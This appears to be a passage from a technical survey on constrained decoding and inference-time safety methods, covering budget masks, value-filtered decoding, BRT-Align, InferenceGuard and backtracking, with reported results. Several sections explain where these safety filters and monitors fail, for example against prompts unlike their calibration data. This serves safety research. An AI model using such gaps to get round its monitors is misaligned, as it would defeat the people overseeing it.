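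Mündler and colleagues tested six models with 2 to 34 billion parameters on 159 programming tasks from the HumanEval collection and 384 from MBPP. Because their monitor does not cover all of TypeScript, they applied it only where a model's unconstrained program had failed to compile. When the models wrote programs from a description, the monitor removed 75 per cent of the compile errors on HumanEval and 56 per cent on MBPP. Eliminating every grammar error would have removed only 9 and 5 per cent. The share of programs that passed their tests rose by only 3.5 per cent on average. For Gemma 2 27B on HumanEval, it rose from 69.5 to 71.2 per cent.

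When Mündler and colleagues had the monitor test the whole vocabulary at every step, every task exceeded a five-minute limit. Their software instead picks a token, tests it, and picks again only if the test fails. With Gemma 2 2B, the first pick passed 99.4 per cent of the time. The median time per task rose by 39 per cent on HumanEval and 52 per cent on MBPP.

Nagy and colleagues tested three models with 7 to 13 billion parameters on rewriting 10 short programs as equivalent ones and on writing 72 TypeScript programs. They ran each task at five temperatures, with a limit of 150 seconds per run. A TypeScript program counted as a success if it compiled, whether or not it performed the assigned task.

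| Method | Successful rewrites (of 150) | TypeScript programs that compiled (of 1,080) |
|---|---|---|
| No constraint | 26 | 781 |
| Grammar only | 39 | 651 |
| ChopChop | 124 | 932 |
| Mündler and colleagues' monitor | not tested | 1,035 |

On TypeScript, enforcing grammar alone did worse than enforcing nothing, because ChopChop's grammar covers only a small part of the language and blocked programs that would have compiled. Nagy and colleagues attribute the other monitor's better result to its wider coverage of TypeScript. A monitor whose rule is narrower than the real standard will reject good outputs.

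### Rules that no monitor can decide

For some rules, no program can tell in every case whether a prefix is completable, even though checking a finished text is easy. Suppose a rule requires an output to consist of a program followed by a number n, where the program stops within n steps. A finished output can be checked by running the program for n steps. But a prefix that contains only the program is completable if and only if the program eventually stops. Deciding whether it stops is the halting problem, which no algorithm can solve for every program.

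A length limit makes the check possible in principle, but there are too many possible endings to try. Designers of monitors therefore accept some errors or simplify the rule. Nagy and colleagues note that even for their TypeScript monitor, no version could be both sound and complete. For the rewriting tasks, ChopChop replaces the test for true equivalence, which is undecidable even for finished programs, with a test based on a list of permitted changes, such as swapping x + y for y + x. Among 600 outputs from the two simpler methods, Nagy and colleagues found only 8 that were arguably equivalent but failed this test.

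Designers can also change the language to make partial programs easier to check. Li, Rahili and Zhao (2025), in *Correctness-Guaranteed Code Generation via Constrained Decoding*, designed sLua, a simplified version of Lua, for generating video game rules while the game runs. sLua requires types to be stated early, so a half-written program has few possible interpretations and the checker can track them all. Their decoder produces only programs that obey sLua's rules, and it can produce every such program. With further restrictions on the language, they could also guarantee that the programs run without errors and stop.

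### Completable at every step but never finished

A decoder can keep every prefix completable and still never produce a valid output. *Mitigating Bias in Locally Constrained Decoding via Tractable Proposals* (Dang, Song and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a model that keeps writing opening brackets. After each one, closing brackets could still complete the text, but the model reaches the length limit without writing them, so the output is invalid. As far as Dang and colleagues know, the widely used systems for constrained decoding, including OpenAI's, do not prevent this.

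Masking can even cause such loops by pushing a model into text that it continues badly. In one of Mündler and colleagues' runs, the monitor stopped CodeLlama 34B from calling a sorting function on a number, because numbers do not have one. The model converted the number to text instead, then kept cutting, splitting, reversing and rejoining that text without finishing the program. Mündler and colleagues attribute the remaining compile errors in their tests to loops of this kind.

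Nagy and colleagues describe a similar conflict, in which a model declares a variable as constant and later tries to change it. ChopChop allows the declaration, since many correct programs contain one, but blocks the change. The rest of the program depended on that change, and in such cases the model often fills the remaining space with blanks or comments. The prefix therefore has low policy-relative recoverability, even though it can still be completed.

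A higher length limit does not necessarily help. *Stay Within Your Bounds* (Collura, Tit and colleagues, 2026) tested an existing decoder, SynCode, with Llama 3.1 8B on 100 JSON tasks. When the limit was raised from 512 to 4,096 tokens, the average time per output rose from 13 to 114 seconds, which suggests that some outputs ran to the limit each time. The share of outputs that matched the required schema stayed at 83 per cent. Unclosed brackets cannot explain the other 17 per cent, since every output was valid JSON.

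### Counting the tokens needed to finish

To make sure that a text finishes within its token limit, the decoder needs the text's distance from a valid end. The basin iteration already provides this distance. With r tokens left, the text can still finish if its state joined the basin in round r or earlier.

Asadulaev's *budget mask* applies this test to every token. In a slightly simplified form, which ignores text that the format itself forces, the definitions are:

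need(s) = 0 if the text may end in state s; otherwise, the smallest cost(s, t) over all tokens t that the format allows

cost(s, t) = 1 + need(s′), where s′ is the state after token t

With r tokens left, the mask allows t only if cost(s, t) ≤ r.

Collura and colleagues use a toy format in which a valid output is a string of balanced brackets followed by an x, such as x or (())x. If k brackets are open, completing the output takes k closing brackets and the x, so need = k + 1. Opening another bracket uses one token and raises need to k + 2, for a total of k + 3. The table shows a model that opens a bracket whenever it can, with a limit of five tokens.

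| Text so far | Tokens left | Tokens needed to finish | Cost of another "(" | Does the budget mask allow "("? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (nothing) | 5 | 1 | 3 | Yes |
| ( | 4 | 2 | 4 | Yes |
| (( | 3 | 3 | 5 | No |
| (() | 2 | 2 | 4 | No |
| (()) | 1 | 1 | 3 | No |

The output is (())x, which is valid and exactly five tokens long. An ordinary mask would allow "(" in every row, and the same model would end with five open brackets.

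Asadulaev proved that the budget mask is the least restrictive valid mask for any format that a finite automaton describes. If at least one valid output fits within the limit, every output written under the mask is valid, whatever the model and sampling method. Any mask that allows even one more token loses this guarantee.

The proof of the first part shows that need(s) ≤ r, which is assumed at the start, holds at every step. If it holds now and the text may not end yet, some token leads to a valid end in exactly need(s) tokens, counting itself, so the mask allows at least one token. Every token the mask allows can lead to a valid end within r tokens, counting itself, so the next state needs at most the r − 1 tokens that remain. When no tokens remain, need(s) is zero and the text may end. For the second part, suppose a mask also allowed a token that could only lead to a valid end in more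 than r tokens, counting itself. A model that gave this token a high enough probability would write it and could then no longer reach a valid end in time.

In Asadulaev's tests with a 2-billion-parameter model and tight limits, all 90 JSON outputs were valid with the budget mask, compared with 3 of 90 without it. The theorem doesn't cover formats with unlimited nesting. For these, Asadulaev used a more cautious estimate of the tokens needed, and 54 of 61 outputs were valid with the mask, compared with 2 of 61 without it. The mask has no effect until the output nears the limit. For the JSON schemas in these tests, it could block a token only within the last 17 to 38 tokens.

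Collura and colleagues developed *distance-guided decoding* for nested formats. An exact table of distances would be infinite because a stack can grow without limit, so they compute distances only up to a maximum nesting depth. If the computed distance is short enough, the text can finish in time, but it may still be able to do so when the distance is too long. The decoder uses *beam search*, which develops several candidate texts in parallel. It drops candidates too far from a valid end and raises the scores of tokens that lead towards one. If the table shows at the start that a valid output fits within the limit, the decoder always returns one.

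The experiments used three models with 3 to 8 billion parameters and a limit of 120 tokens. The models wrote JSON records, SQL database queries, and formulas in linear temporal logic (LTL) that describe what a drone should do over time. Every output was grammatically valid. The ranges below cover the three models.

| Output | Tasks | Measure of success | No constraint | Distance-guided |
|---|---|---|---|---|
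| JSON | 100 | Matches the schema | 49–87% | 100% |
| SQL | 1,034 | Returns the right result | 46–61% | 52–63% |
| LTL | 6,185 | Equivalent to the correct formula | 10–31% | 22–32% |

The SQL queries took 11 to 15 times as long with constraints as without them. The SQL distances have to be computed only once, which took 3 hours and 40 minutes for queries nested up to three deep.

Some formats are too complex for a table of distances. Zhang (2026), in *Structural Automata for Neural Semantic Parsing*, studied models that turn sentences into graphs of their meaning, where an early item may refer to a later one. Zhang's decoder always keeps one complete ending that it has already checked. When the model favours a token other than the next one in that ending, the decoder looks for a new ending that starts with the favoured token and fits within the limit. If it finds one, it writes the token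 and keeps the new ending. Otherwise, it writes the next token of the old ending.

This decoder completed all 1,132 test graphs under a limit of 68 tokens, while ordinary masking completed 93.5 per cent. Its average score for similarity to the correct graph was 91.3 out of 100, compared with 86.3 for ordinary masking. Zhang also tested an unreliable search for endings by withholding half of the new endings at random. A decoder that needed a new ending at each step then completed 572 graphs, while the decoder that kept an ending in reserve still completed all of them.

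### How masking distorts the model's probabilities

Masking changes which valid outputs a model tends to write. Suppose a user asks whether it rained yesterday, and the only permitted answers are "It rained." and "Dry." The probabilities are invented, and each phrase counts as one token. Without constraints, the model starts with "It" 90 per cent of the time and answers "Dry." the other 10 per cent. After "It", the model continues with "was dry." 99 per cent of the time and "rained." 1 per cent.

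| Answer | No constraint | Masking | Correct share among permitted answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| It was dry. | 0.891 | 0 | 0 |
| It rained. | 0.009 | 0.9 | 0.083 |
| Dry. | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.917 |

Without the mask, 99 per cent of the model's answers are that it was dry, but with the mask, 90 per cent are that it rained. The mask allows "It" because a permitted answer starts that way, and then leaves "rained." as the only continuation. A budget mask would not help, since "It rained." is short enough to fit the budget.

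The correct method would weight each token by the chance that the model goes on to a valid end, which is the policy-relative recoverability V of the resulting text. If p(t | x) is the model's probability for token t after the text x, then:

correct probability of t ∝ p(t | x) · V(xt)

probability under masking ∝ p(t | x) · [1 if xt is completable, otherwise 0]

Masking thus treats a 1 per cent chance of a valid ending as if it were certain. The simplest correction is *rejection sampling*, which generates whole answers without constraints until one is valid. It produces valid answers in exactly the right proportions, and in the example it takes about nine attempts on average. Complicated rules may require far too many attempts, and the failures tend to cluster on the same inputs. When Zhang trained a model on only 600 sentences, eight attempts produced no valid graph for 10.2 per cent of the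 inputs, 13 times the share expected if the attempts had failed independently.

*Sequential Monte Carlo* generates many copies of the answer in parallel and corrects their shares along the way. With 1,000 copies in the example, about 900 start with "It" and 100 with "Dry." At the next step, the mask leaves only 1 per cent of the model's probability for the copies that start with "It", so each gets a weight of 0.01. Together they count as 9 copies against 100, which restores the correct shares. The software then draws a new set of copies according to these weights. The method becomes exact as the number of copies grows, but it can fail badly with a few. With five copies, there is a 59 per cent chance that all start with "It", in which case reweighting cannot recover "Dry."

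Dang and colleagues reduce the number of copies by estimating V in advance. They train a much simpler statistical model to imitate the language model, then combine it with the automaton for the rule to compute the probability of a valid ending after each token. In tests on requests to software tools, sentences with required keywords, and SQL, they needed significantly fewer copies than with ordinary masking.

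Sampling outputs in better proportions does not always produce better answers. Collura and colleagues also ran GenLM, a program that uses sequential Monte Carlo, on their SQL tasks. The share of queries that returned the right result rose from 54 to 59 per cent with Llama 3.1 8B but fell from 61 to 52 per cent with Qwen2.5 7B.

### Valid outputs that are wrong or harmful

An output can satisfy a formal rule and still be useless. All the LTL formulas from distance-guided decoding were valid, but at least two thirds described the wrong plan. When Collura and colleagues switched off beam search and the raised scores, Llama 3.1 8B still wrote only valid SQL. However, 22 per cent of its queries returned the right result, compared with 54 per cent without constraints. With a single candidate, the decoder more often had to replace the model's token with one that merely fit the grammar.

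Tight token limits can have a similar effect. When Asadulaev cut the limit for a conference record to 48 tokens, the record still matched its schema, but the list of attendees shrank from three people to one, named only as "Dr." At 32 tokens, the record still matched the schema even though the venue and city were blank and the list was empty.

A loose rule may not exclude ordinary prose. In the small language that Nagy and colleagues used for rewriting programs, a row of words counts as a series of function calls. When only the grammar constrained its output, CodeLlama 7B produced "Here is an equivalent refactored version of the program using explicit variable" as a program. ChopChop's stricter rule blocked such outputs because they use names that the original program does not contain.

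A correctly formatted action can also be harmful. In the database migration, the request `{"action": "delete", "target": "old_database"}` is valid JSON whether or not the copy is complete. A stricter rule could require a successful verification before deletion, if the software records one. For much harmful text, no such rule exists, so a judge has to estimate, rather than prove, whether a half-written answer can still end well.

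## Estimating whether a partial text can still end well

Without a formal rule, a judge has to decide whether a finished answer is acceptable. For mathematical reasoning, the judge can be a program that compares the final result with the known one. Judging a half-written answer is harder because the judge has to predict how it may end.

The most direct method is to let the model continue many times from the same point, as Shen and colleagues did with coding agents. The share of endings that the judge accepts estimates V_π, the policy-relative recoverability of the prefix.

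### Sampling continuations

One accepted continuation shows that a good continuation exists, whereas a series of failures shows only that this model seldom finds one. Suppose the model succeeds from a given prefix with probability p. The chance that n independent continuations all fail is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this chance to 5 per cent gives the highest success rate that n failures leave open, with 95 per cent confidence:

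p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

| Continuations, all of which failed | Highest success rate still compatible |
|---|---|
| 16 | 17% |
| 32 | 8.9% |
| 100 | 3.0% |
| 1,000 | 0.3% |

For large n the bound is close to 3/n, and it never reaches zero. In the earlier example, "The capital of Australia is Sydney" had a correct continuation that the model would write on average once in 200 attempts. A sample of 16 continuations from that point would miss it 92 per cent of the time. It would take 598 continuations to have a 95 per cent chance of seeing it at least once.

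A single success may be the judge's mistake. If the judge wrongly accepts 1 in 100 bad endings, it will accept at least one of 100 bad endings about 63 per cent of the time. A lone success is therefore worth checking again before concluding that the prefix is recoverable.

The same statistics can put an upper bound on the probability of harm. Nazeri and colleagues bound the chance that a model answers a given prompt harmfully with Clopper–Pearson intervals, which extend the formula above to any number of harmful answers among n samples. These intervals hold only with a stated confidence, and rare harms require many samples. To show with 95 per cent confidence that fewer than one answer in a million is harmful, a tester would need about three million answers, none of them harmful.

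Nazeri and colleagues' main contribution is a method for finding lower bounds on the probability of harm that hold with certainty. The probability of a text is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, so finding one harmful text shows that the total probability of harm is at least that product. Finding more harmful texts raises the bound, provided that none of the texts begins with another. Harmful texts are hard to find because the number of branches is astronomical. To decide which branches to explore first, they use features of the model's internal state, and they obtain useful lower bounds even when harm is extremely rare.

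This method would work equally well for good endings. In the Australia example, a search that follows "'s" and then "neighbour Canberra." finds a correct ending whose probability is 0.02 × 0.25 = 0.005. This proves, without any sampling, that the prefix is recoverable. A search that finds nothing leaves the lower bound at zero, so it can't show that a prefix is unrecoverable.

### Learned value functions

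Sampling is too slow to guide an answer while the model writes it. Sampling sixteen continuations after every token of a 500-token answer would mean generating about two million tokens. Developers therefore train a *value function*, usually a small neural network that predicts V_π directly. Its input is the model's internal state, a list of often several thousand numbers that the model computes to choose its next token.

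To train the network, developers let the model write many answers and have the judge label each one. They then give every prefix of an answer the whole answer's label. Since similar prefixes can end well or badly, the network minimizes its error by predicting the share that end well. It can then score a new prefix almost instantly, but the score applies only to the model that wrote the training answers. Engineers use similar predictors to anticipate robot failures.

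### Filtering tokens by value

Once software can estimate the value of each possible next token, it can steer the model away from bad endings. Einbinder, Davidov and colleagues (2026), in *Selective Safety Steering via Value-Filtered Decoding*, propose to forbid every token that would bring the chance of a safe ending below a threshold c:

filtered probability of t ∝ p(t | x) · [1 if V(xt) ≥ c, otherwise 0]

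This resembles the masking of formal languages, which forbids only tokens that leave no valid ending. The aim is to change as few answers as possible, because changing an answer that would have been safe anyway may make it less helpful or fluent. Einbinder and colleagues call such a change an unnecessary intervention and prove a limit on how often it happens.

The proof relies on the fact that a prefix's exact value equals the average value after the next token, weighted by the model's probabilities. For example, a value of 0.9 may rise to 0.95 or fall to 0.85 with equal chance, so the average is still 0.9. Mathematicians call such a quantity a *martingale*, and the standard example is a gambler's money in a fair game.

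An average cannot exceed all its parts, so at least one possible next token keeps the value at least as high as it is now. If the prompt has a value of at least c, a filter with exact values therefore always has a token to choose. Einbinder and colleagues also prove that the filtered model is at least as likely to end safely as the original, and that its chance of a safe ending never drops below c.

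A second consequence is that the value rarely falls very low in an answer that ends safely. Suppose the unfiltered model answers a prompt safely 90 per cent of the time, and c is 0.1. The limit on unnecessary interventions can be worked out by counting:

1. Of 1,000 unfiltered answers, about 900 end safely and 100 do not.
2. Some answers reach a value below 0.1 at some point. By the definition of value, fewer than one in ten of these end safely, so there are more than nine unsafe ones for every safe one.
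3. Only 100 answers are unsafe in total, so at most 100/9, or about 11, of the safe answers can have dropped below 0.1.
4. Eleven out of 900 is about 1.2 per cent. These are the only safe answers that the filter would change.

With p for the share of safe answers, the same reasoning gives the general bound:

share of safe answers changed ≤ c/(1 − c) × (1 − p)/p

Einbinder and colleagues derive this from Ville's inequality, which limits the chance that a player in a fair game ever multiplies the starting stake by a given number. For a collection of prompts, they average the second factor over all of them.

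| Threshold c | Bound if 90% of answers are safe | Bound if 50% are safe |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.2% | 11% |
| 0.3 | 4.8% | 43% |
| 0.5 | 11% | 100% |

A threshold of 0.1 interferes with few safe answers, but it also allows a prefix from which nine out of ten continuations are harmful. Stricter thresholds give more protection but a weaker guarantee against interfering with safe answers.

### When the value is only an estimate

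A learned value function need not behave like a martingale. Suppose the network assigns too low a value, 0.05, to any partial answer that mentions a drug dose. The filter with c = 0.1 would then interfere with every safe answer that mentions one. The second step of the argument fails because far more than one in ten of the answers below the threshold would have ended safely.

The safety guarantees also fail, and the filter may now reject every token. In practice, the software draws several candidate tokens and accepts the first one whose estimated value is above the threshold. If none passes, it takes the one with the highest estimated value.

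Einbinder and colleagues use *conformal calibration*, which sets the threshold from examples, to restore the limit on unnecessary interventions. They let the unfiltered model answer fresh prompts, keep the safe answers and record the lowest estimated value for each. If there are 99 safe answers and the developer is willing to intervene in 10 per cent of such answers, the threshold is the tenth lowest of the 99 recorded values. A new safe answer's lowest value is equally likely to take any rank among the 100, so it has at most a 10 per cent chance of falling below the threshold.

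This guarantee holds for any network, however inaccurate, as long as the new prompts and answers resemble the calibration examples. People trying to trick a model into harmful answers may well write prompts unlike those examples. The guarantee also limits only how often safe answers are rejected. A poor network gives low values to many safe answers, which forces the threshold down and lets more harmful answers through. Even a network that produced random numbers could pass calibration while giving no protection against harmful answers.

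Einbinder and colleagues tested the filter on Mistral 7B, Llama 3.1 8B and a small Gemma 4 model, with prompts from three safety datasets. The table shows the settings they used in one comparison.

| Dataset | Harmless answers without filter | Harmless answers with filter | Target limit on safe answers changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | 84% | 93.5% | 45% |
| BeaverTails | 86% | 92.5% | 65% |
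| PKU-SafeRLHF | 76% | 93.5% | 85% |

The filter removed roughly half to three quarters of the harmful answers, but at settings far more intrusive than the 1.2 per cent in the worked example. The measured rate of unnecessary interventions closely followed the chosen limit. A filtered answer need not be worse than the original, and across the experiments the filter's answers were more similar to the original model's than those of the rival methods.

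One of those rivals, controlled decoding, weights every token's probability by its value instead of forbidding the worst tokens. At the setting chosen for this comparison, 79.5 to 90.5 per cent of its answers were harmless. Einbinder and colleagues then added random errors to the value estimates, up to twice as large as the values' normal variation within an answer. The filter produced more harmless answers than controlled decoding in 14 of 15 conditions. The filter uses a hard threshold, so an error matters only if it moves a token across it, whereas every error changes the probabilities in controlled decoding.

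Llama 3.1 8B both labelled the training answers and judged the final results. If it consistently misses some kind of harm, the value function will learn to miss it too, and the evaluation will not reveal the problem.

### Where the model is heading

Karnik and Bansal (2025), in *Preemptive Detection and Steering of LLM Misalignment via Latent Reachability*, take their method, BRT-Align, from the control theory of vehicles and robots. Its central concept is the *backward reachable tube*, the set of states from which a system enters the failure set within a given time whatever the controller does:

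B = { z₀ : for every choice of controls, z_τ is in the failure set at some τ ≤ T }

For the braking car, the tube contains every combination of speed and distance from which a crash within time T is unavoidable. With a long enough time limit, it consists of all the failed and doomed states, which together are everything outside the viability kernel. In BRT-Align, the state z is the internal vector for the latest token, the controls are small changes to that vector, and failure means offensive text.

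To compute this tube exactly, Karnik and Bansal would have to consider every possible series of changes. They instead train a network on what happens when nobody intervenes and the model always picks its most probable token. A classifier trained on about 58 million tweets estimates how likely the text is to be offensive after each token, and ℓ is 0.5 minus that probability. The value of a state is the lowest ℓ that the model will reach from there:

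V(zₜ) = the minimum of ℓ(z_τ) for τ from t to T

A value of zero or less means that the classifier will label the text offensive at some point on this path. The harmful ending that Karnik and Bansal call "inevitable" in such a state is inevitable only for an uncorrected model that always picks the most probable token. A similar monitor for cars would predict each car's path as if the driver never braked, so it would flag a car travelling at 20 metres per second when it is 100 metres from the wall, although that car needs only 25 metres to stop.

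One version of the network learns the minimum over the whole remaining path by passing warnings back from later tokens to earlier ones, and the other learns only whether the finished text is offensive. They performed as follows on Llama 2 7B.

| Version | Offensive answers flagged | Inoffensive answers left unflagged |
|---|---|---|
| Whole path | 98.5% | 75.0% |
| Final text only | 96.0% | 84.0% |

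One of two earlier methods flagged almost every answer, and the other flagged almost none. False alarms are still a problem when most answers are harmless. About 14 per cent of Llama 2 7B's answers to the BeaverTails test prompts were offensive, and at that rate about six in ten alarms from the whole-path version would be false.

The monitor warns early. Across five models with 1.5 to 20 billion parameters, the whole-path version first flagged offensive answers after an average of 7 to 12 tokens. Karnik and Bansal report that the warning typically comes 7 to 10 tokens before the harmful completion.

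When the value falls below a threshold, BRT-Align tries random small changes to the internal vector and applies the one with the highest predicted value. Otherwise it leaves the vector unchanged. On prompts that had produced offensive answers, the whole-path version made between 54 per cent (Falcon 7B) and 85 per cent (Qwen2 1.5B) of the answers inoffensive. The two earlier methods made 12 to 48 per cent inoffensive and took longer.

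These rescues are evidence that a flagged text can still end well. Whenever the monitor flagged a text before it became offensive and steering led to an inoffensive ending, an acceptable continuation must have existed when the text was flagged.

Some of the inoffensive endings made no sense. In one example from Llama 2 7B, steering replaced a request to imagine being the victim of a violent crime with a question about how the reader would feel "in the shoes of a 5000mm snowstorm". Steering also made the answers of four of the five models noticeably less similar in meaning to their prompts. The tests covered only offensive language, so they do not show whether BRT-Align would stop polite instructions for something dangerous.

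### A guarantee with probability one

In *Almost Surely Safe Alignment of Large Language Models at Inference-Time*, Ji, Ramesh and colleagues (2025) prove a safety guarantee that holds almost surely, meaning with probability one, and build a system called InferenceGuard on it.

Each answer starts with a harm budget d. A separate model assigns a cost of zero or more to each token, and the software subtracts it from the budget. The answer fails if the budget runs out. Leaving aside a discount for later tokens, the remaining budget z follows the rule

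z₀ = d, zₜ₊₁ = zₜ − cost of the token at step t

The software adds a budget, z, to the state, much as Doyen and Saint-Pierre added a time allowance to compute the minimal time of crisis. Costs are never negative, so later text cannot restore any budget already spent.

The proof assigns an infinite penalty to running out of budget, so any policy with even a tiny chance of running out has an infinite average penalty. Ji and colleagues conclude that the optimal policy is almost surely safe, meaning that it stays within the budget with probability one, provided that its average penalty is finite.

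The theorem assumes that some policy can answer the prompt without ever exhausting the budget, so it does not show that a given prompt or half-written answer is recoverable. It also concerns the optimal policy, which nobody can compute for a real language model.

InferenceGuard approximates the theorem's optimal policy. It generates several short blocks of tokens, scores them, keeps the best and continues from there. A network called a critic, trained on answers from the unmodified model, predicts whether the budget will last to the end. The critic therefore estimates the original model's chances of staying within the budget, not the optimal policy's. InferenceGuard also replaces the infinite penalty with a large finite one.

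In tests on the PKU-SafeRLHF dataset, all answers from Beaver 7B, a model with safety training, stayed within a budget of 10. For Alpaca 7B, which has no such training, 91 per cent did. This result falls short of "almost surely" because of the approximations.

Sampling bounds support a weaker claim, but it applies to the system that actually runs, including any faults in its critic and search. The dataset has 3,400 test examples. If a system stayed within budget on that many independently drawn prompts, the formula for zero successes, applied to failures, would still allow a failure rate of up to 0.09 per cent on similar prompts.

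Ji and colleagues also considered adding the budget to simpler methods that choose one token at a time, but found it ineffective. The budget had no influence on those methods until it ran out, and by then they could not recover. This is why InferenceGuard needs a prediction of future harm.

### How early reasoning settles the answer

Many models write out many steps before answering a mathematical question. They may detect an error and try another approach, so a wrong step does not always make the final answer wrong.

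Hwang and Kim (2026), in *PS-PPO*, measured how often a solution's outcome is still uncertain late in the working. They had two models solve the 500 problems in MATH-500, always picking the most probable token. They then cut each solution at 50 and 75 per cent of its length and sampled 32 continuations from each cut. The table shows how many of the solutions that originally ended correctly had a success rate below 80 per cent at each cut.

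| Model | Below 80% at the halfway point | Below 80% at three quarters |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math 7B | 16.9% | 7.1% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen 7B | 18.9% | 8.6% |

Most correct solutions were thus already on course by the halfway point. Hwang and Kim use this finding to make training take less compute. Their method often learns from only the first part of each solution. When it includes later tokens, it gives them more weight so that the average update stays the same.

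Hwang and Kim call the solutions in the table "late recovery", which may overstate how often models rescue a failing solution, since a model with a 70 per cent chance of success at the halfway point is already likely to succeed. But the table leaves out every solution that ended wrongly, so it doesn't show how many of those the model could still have saved.

### Recovering from a distraction

Li and Goyal (2025), in *Off-Trajectory Reasoning*, tested recovery directly by inserting misleading text into a model's working. Their *recoverability test* has four steps:

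1. Choose a question that the model can solve on its own.
2. Cut its working after 0, 20, 40, 60 or 80 per cent.
3. Insert the first fifth of the same model's working on a different question.
4. Let the model continue, and check whether it still answers the original question correctly.

A model that ignored the insertion and resumed its work could still succeed, so the starting states are recoverable unless the length limit of about 32,000 tokens leaves too little room to finish. A failure is therefore due to a weakness in the model rather than the lack of a good continuation.

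Li and Goyal tested 15 models with 1.5 to 32 billion parameters. On mathematics questions that every model had solved in all eight attempts, the models recovered 74.9 per cent of the time on average. In the corresponding programming test, the average was 59.1 per cent. This selection of questions shows that skill at mathematics did not predict recovery.

| Model | Average score on mathematics tests | Recovery on shared mathematics questions |
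|---|---|---|
| AM-Thinking 32B | 82.6% | 33.4% |
| Qwen3 30B-A3B | 81.1% | 87.8% |
| QwQ 32B | 80.5% | 79.7% |
| LIMO 32B | 67.3% | 29.3% |
| Qwen3 1.7B | 59.9% | 98.4% |
| R1-Qwen 1.5B | 47.5% | 60.6% |

AM-Thinking 32B had the best average score but the second-worst recovery, so a developer who chose a model by test scores alone could easily pick one that fails to recover from a stray passage.

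The insertion did the most damage at the beginning, before the model had written anything. This is surprising, because models usually start by restating the question, which adds no information to the prompt, and do little reasoning there. Li and Goyal suspected that the restatement anchors the later reasoning. When they kept the first paragraph of the model's original reasoning, average recovery rose above 83.5 per cent for every model except LIMO 32B and AM-Thinking 32B, which stayed below 60 per cent.

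Training also affects recovery. Li and Goyal trained small models on correct solutions by AM-Thinking 32B, QwQ 32B or Qwen3 32B. The three groups reached similar test scores, but the models trained on AM-Thinking's solutions recovered less often. They had learned this weakness from AM-Thinking, even though none of the solutions had a wrong answer. Further training by *reinforcement learning*, in which a model tries problems itself and is rewarded for correct answers, removed this difference. Li and Goyal suggest this helps because it exposes the model to its own failed attempts, whereas copying correct solutions shows it only reasoning that went well.

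The insertions were off-topic, which makes them easier to recognise than a subtle algebraic error. The test may therefore be weak evidence of how well models recover from their own mistakes.

### Whether models can judge their own prospects

In a companion test, Li and Goyal gave ten of the models the beginning of a stronger model's correct solution to mathematics problems that these models could solve at most once in eight attempts. On problems that were hard for all ten, no model succeeded more than 9.2 per cent of the time. A weaker model may thus have almost no chance of completing a beginning that a strong model can complete.

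On each model's own set of hard problems, an average of 18.6 per cent of these beginnings already contained the correct answer. The models often judged that answer to be wrong and went on to an incorrect one, when they only needed to finish.

This is indirect evidence about self-judgement, since Li and Goyal measured whether models succeeded without asking the models to predict it. The results of Einbinder and colleagues and of Karnik and Bansal suggest that a model's internal state contains information about where its text is heading, because a small network can learn to extract it. The model may not use that information when it chooses its next token, or report it accurately when asked. A direct test would be to ask a model for its chance of success at many points in its working and compare each answer with the success rate of continuations sampled from that point.

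## Backtracking during text generation

*Backtracking* means discarding some of the generated tokens and continuing from an earlier prefix. Ordinary generation only adds tokens, so a bad beginning limits everything that follows. Letting the model delete tokens as well can enlarge the capture basin but never shrink it, because every action available before is still available. Deleting a sentence would make room for a result in the trial summary that had used 49 of its 50 words without mentioning one.

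With unlimited deletion, every prefix is recoverable if the prompt is, since the model can delete everything and start again. In practice, both the length of the finished text and the total number of generated tokens are limited, and deleting frees room only under the first limit. Suppose the software stops after 200 generated tokens and a good answer takes 80. A model that notices a fault after 110 tokens can use one token on a command to start again and still have 89 left. After 130 tokens, it would have only 69 left, so it can succeed only if it keeps a useful part of what it wrote.

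For text that is harmful under Nazeri and colleagues' definition, deletion is the only way back, because no addition can make it harmless.

Models already correct themselves by writing more text. *The Value Axis* (2026) found phrases such as "Wait", "Hold on" or "I made a mistake" in 1,584 of 4,550 solutions to problems from the AIME, an American mathematics competition. Any mistake corrected this way stays in the text, where it can still mislead a reader and influence the model's later tokens.

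### Text that nobody has read yet

Deleting text only undoes it if nobody has read or executed it. Many chat programs *stream* their output, showing each token as soon as the model generates it, so a user may have read a sentence before the program deletes it. A program that *buffers* its output holds back the newest tokens for a while and can delete them without anyone noticing.

*CARE* (Hu, Huang and colleagues, 2025) holds the latest 40 tokens in a buffer before showing them to the user. A separate guard model checks the whole text after every 20 new tokens, so each token goes through two checks before the user sees it. If the guard model finds the text unsafe, the software clears the buffer, restores the language model's internal state from 40 tokens earlier and generates a new passage. It makes at most five attempts. The user has already seen any fault that is more than 40 tokens old.

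They tested this with Qwen2.5 7B on prompts from BeaverTails. Without any intervention, 12.3 per cent of the answers were harmful. Contrastive decoding, a known remedy, lowers the probability of tokens that a deliberately unsafe model favours. Applying it to every token at full strength cut the harmful share to 6.6 per cent, but made the answers so bad that a judge almost never preferred them to GPT-4o's. When the software applied it only when replacing passages it had just deleted, 4.6 per cent of the answers were harmful and the judge preferred about half of them to GPT-4o's. Hu and colleagues' own remedy did slightly better on both counts. In it, the model replaces the deleted passage with a short self-criticism that begins with an apology, then continues from there.

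The user has to wait for 40 tokens at the start and another 40 at each rewrite. With the self-criticism method, the average wait was 57 tokens, which implies 0.43 rewrites per answer.

Software runs an agent's tool request only once the request is complete, so a system can correct it before it has any effect. *Enforcing Temporal Constraints for LLM Agents* (2025) describes a system that checks a request against rules, such as the required order of actions, while the model is still writing it. If the request breaks a rule, the system deletes only the tokens after the last part that complied, which can be as small as a single argument. Once the request has run, deleting its text does not undo its changes to files or databases.

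### Starting the whole answer again

In CARE, a second model decides when to backtrack. In the earlier *Backtracking Improves Generation Safety*, Zhang, Chi and colleagues (2024) trained the language model itself to decide, using a special *reset token*. When the model writes this token, the software shows the user only what comes after it. The earlier text stays in the model's context, where it may help the model write something safer.

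The training data contained a safe and an unsafe answer to each risky prompt. Zhang and colleagues used them in two stages:

1. They cut the unsafe answer at random points until a classifier labelled the beginning unsafe. They then trained the model to follow this beginning with the reset token and the safe answer. The unsafe beginning was not part of what the model learned to write.
2. They trained the model on pairs of outputs, one better than the other. An unsafe beginning followed by a reset and a safe answer ranked above the full unsafe answer. A safe answer ranked above a safe beginning followed by a reset and an unsafe answer.

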